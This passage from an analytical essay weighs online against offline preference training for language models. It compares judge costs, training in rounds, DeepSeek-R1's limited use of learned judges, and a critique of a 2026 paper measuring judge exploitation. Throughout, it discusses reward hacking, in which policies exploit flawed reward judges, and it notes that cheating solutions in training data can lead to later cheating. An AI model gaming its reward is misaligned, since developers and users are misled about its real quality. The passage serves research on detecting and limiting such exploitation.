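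Those results do show that training in rounds can close the quality gap when the judge is right. The table gives the 70-billion-parameter policy's win rate against its starting model on held-out user requests. In the online column, each round is a separate online run that uses the latest policy as its reference model.

| Round | Offline training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% |
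| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% |

On AlpacaEval requests, online training stayed slightly ahead in the third round, at 93.8% against 92.2%. The offline rounds also used more training data. The first used 120,000 requests and each later one used 100,000, while the 70-billion-parameter online runs stopped after at most 16,000 each. The table is therefore a fair guide to what repeated offline training can achieve, but it doesn't compare the methods with equal amounts of training data.

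A direct test of the compromise would repeat these rounds with the weaker judge and track the gold judge's scores. If the scores kept rising for three rounds, the case for rounds would be much stronger. They could also fall, because updating the reference model compounds the judge's errors. Sun and colleagues argue that updating the reference differs from lowering $\beta$ because the quality of each new reference model is better controlled. That is true if somebody checks the new model with something other than the judge that trained it.

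### Using a judge once or keeping it available

Online training often needs many more judgments than offline training. If the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, the long run by Guo and colleagues needs about 3.1 million judge calls, while a fixed set of 60,000 pairs needs 120,000.

But offline training can require more judge calls than online training. At NVIDIA, the online runs for the 70-billion-parameter policy scored at most 64,000 responses each, with four responses to each request. The first offline dataset required scores for at least 240,000, because the researchers sampled several responses to each of the 120,000 requests and kept two. Yet online training with the weaker judge barely improved the policy. Exposure to exploitation therefore depends less on the number of judge calls than on how many times the policy can change in response to the judge's verdicts and be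 scored again.

Online and offline training differ more consistently in how fast the judge needs to be. Suppose a careful judge takes 30 seconds to reach a verdict. In an online run of 12,000 steps, waiting for it would add 100 hours, even with enough copies of the judge to score all of a step's batch at once. For offline training, 100 copies could complete all 120,000 verdicts in ten hours before training starts, and the developer could then shut them down. Training in rounds has one such wait per round, so even a judge that takes a day to label a batch is practical if there are only three rounds.

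This matters most for human judges. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 labelled pairs, to visibly change a policy's behaviour. At one minute per pair, labelling them would take one person more than two years of full-time work. They call online human feedback prohibitively expensive. Labelling 60,000 pairs for offline training would take 1,000 hours, which a team could finish in a few weeks. Offline training therefore lets a developer use judges that are too slow for online training, some of which may be better than any judge that is fast enough.

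A judge that stays in use throughout training also occupies hardware. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train their policy and 8 more for inference, or 16 more when they trained on both tasks together. Updating the generator less often let generation and scoring continue without waiting for each training step, but it didn't reduce the number of responses to score. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the helpfulness judge had the same architecture as the policy plus a layer that outputs a score, so keeping such a judge available takes about as much memory as another copy of the policy.

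### The reasons developers give

The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives one of the clearest statements that developers limited their use of a judge because they feared the model would exploit it. The final reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the learned preference judges only in the last 400, after finding that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. If this stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 responses, the judges scored at most about 205,000 responses. By comparison, rule-based checks scored about 5.3 million responses during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model that learned only from reasoning tasks.

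DeepSeek used the helpfulness judge only briefly online, even though it had prepared the judge's training data with the kinds of checks that suit a fixed dataset. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to compare each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear average preference. They also balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses across the 66,000 pairs.

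DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks and gave two reasons. Its researchers had seen policies exploit such judges in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the judges would have taken substantial computing power and complicated the process. The two reasons are connected, because a developer has to retrain a judge more often if the policy keeps finding its weaknesses. Exploitation may therefore account for some of the computing power and complexity that developers attribute to retraining.

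DeepSeek, however, kept training online and used the learned judge for less of it, alongside rule-based rewards for reasoning. Results from Lanchantin and colleagues support combining the two kinds of reward. When they trained on mathematics first and then on chat alone, Math500 accuracy fell to 33.3%. Training on both at once gave 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from mathematics alone, and the AlpacaEval score was slightly higher than after chat training alone.

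Other researchers who favour offline methods mostly give practical reasons:

- Hu and colleagues say that offline training is much simpler, may come with guarantees that it converges, and suits prototypes and developers with limited resources.
- The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents preference optimization as a way to reduce the computing cost of online reinforcement learning and make training more stable.
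- Lanchantin and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity to its simplicity, and value training in rounds mainly for its efficiency.

None of the three gives exploitation of the judge as a reason to train offline. NVIDIA's researchers do, but they put the high cost of online generation first. These few works can't show how often fear of exploitation decides a company's choice, since companies publish only some of their reasoning. But they suggest that offline training would remain popular even if judges couldn't be exploited.

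Stability is also a weaker argument for DPO than it may seem. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge and had to change the optimizer's settings to prevent it. At NVIDIA, several online runs with one loss crashed, while all the online runs with another stayed stable. The loss and the training settings seem to matter at least as much as whether the responses are generated during training.

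### A cautious offline stage before online training

Many developers train offline first and online afterwards. A large $\beta$ in the offline stage keeps the policy close to the reference model, which should make its outputs easier for the online judge to score. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the policy this close can instead make its later exploitation of the judge worse.

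They trained Qwen3-14B with offline DPO at three values of $\beta$ and then trained each policy online on school mathematics problems. The online judge was the average of three small reward models, which had learned from general preference data. To measure exploitation, they compared the judge's average score $\bar r(t)$ at step $t$ with the policy's true accuracy $\bar r^*(t)$, each relative to its starting value:

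$$G(t)=\frac{\bar r(t)}{|\bar r(0)|+\epsilon}-\frac{\bar r^*(t)}{|\bar r^*(0)|+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They then added up the positive values of $G$ over the run. The total was 31.1 for the smallest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the largest.

The paper's explanation of this pattern contradicts itself. According to its causal diagram and conclusion, cautious training pushes the policy's responses away from the judge's training data. But the measured average distance fell, from about 0.175 at the smallest $\beta$ to 0.163 at the largest. In the main text, Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cautious policies' responses were less varied, so the reward models disagreed more within a narrow region. The disagreement did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09.

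But the evidence for reduced variety is weak. The policies' entropy, which measures how evenly they spread probability over possible next words, was almost the same at all three values of $\beta$. The paper states that entropy can't rise as $\beta$ increases, but its appendix derives the opposite. One would usually expect the appendix's result, since a small $\beta$ lets the policy concentrate on a few high-scoring responses.

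The measure of exploitation is also fragile. For the least cautious policy, $G$ reached a low of minus three million. The formula would produce such a value if the policy got no problems right in the first evaluation and about 36% right in a later one, because the second term would then divide 0.36 by $\epsilon$. If that happened, the totals partly reflect luck in the first evaluation. Even if the totals are sound, three values would be in increasing order by chance one time in six.

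Another reason to doubt that the offline stage caused the result is that the online penalty also grew with $\beta$, so the three policies were trained differently online. Repeating the experiment with the same online penalty, more values of $\beta$ and several runs at each would show whether the effect is real. Until then, the result gives developers little reason to make offline training less cautious. There is better support for the earlier finding that a few cheating solutions in the training data can make a policy cheat in later reinforcement learning, which is a reason to take care with the offline stage.

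### Conditions that favour each choice

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA conclude by recommending repeated online training for developers with a strong reward model or a program that can check answers, and repeated offline rounds for those with enough human labellers. Online training is sensible when a program checks answers reliably. It is riskier with a reward model that merely seems strong, because high accuracy on stored responses doesn't show that the judge will stay accurate while a model is trained against it.

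A rough calculation shows how much risk the extra quality is worth. Let $G_{\mathrm{on}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{off}}$ be the improvements from successful online and offline training, and let $L$ be the harm from releasing a policy with an undetected exploit. If offline training carries no such risk, online training is better on average when the probability of an undetected exploit is below

$$\frac{G_{\mathrm{on}}-G_{\mathrm{off}}}{G_{\mathrm{on}}+L}.$$

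Suppose offline training gives half the improvement of online training, as in most of the results from Lanchantin and colleagues. If an exploit would do as much harm as successful online training does good, the highest acceptable chance of an exploit is 25%. If it would do ten times as much harm, the highest acceptable chance is 4.5%. So the same judge might be good enough to train a story-writing assistant online but too risky for one that gives medical advice.

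Offline training is the better choice when the most trustworthy judge is slow, as with expert reviewers, or when an exploit would be both harmful and hard to spot. It also suits a developer with little computing power who needs only a modest improvement.

Training in rounds makes sense when the developer wants more improvement than one offline run provides and can inspect several sets of labels. It offers little protection against the judge's errors if the same judge labels every round unchecked. Two or three rounds with fresh human labels are probably safer than dozens with automatic labels, though no experiment described here has compared the two using an imperfect judge.

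Online training is easiest to justify when a program can check most answers. With a learned judge, the developer needs an independent measure of quality to decide when to stop, and should keep the run short if that measure is expensive. For a policy trained on both kinds of task, DeepSeek's schedule is a reasonable example to follow. It uses program-checked rewards throughout training and adds the learned judge only near the end.
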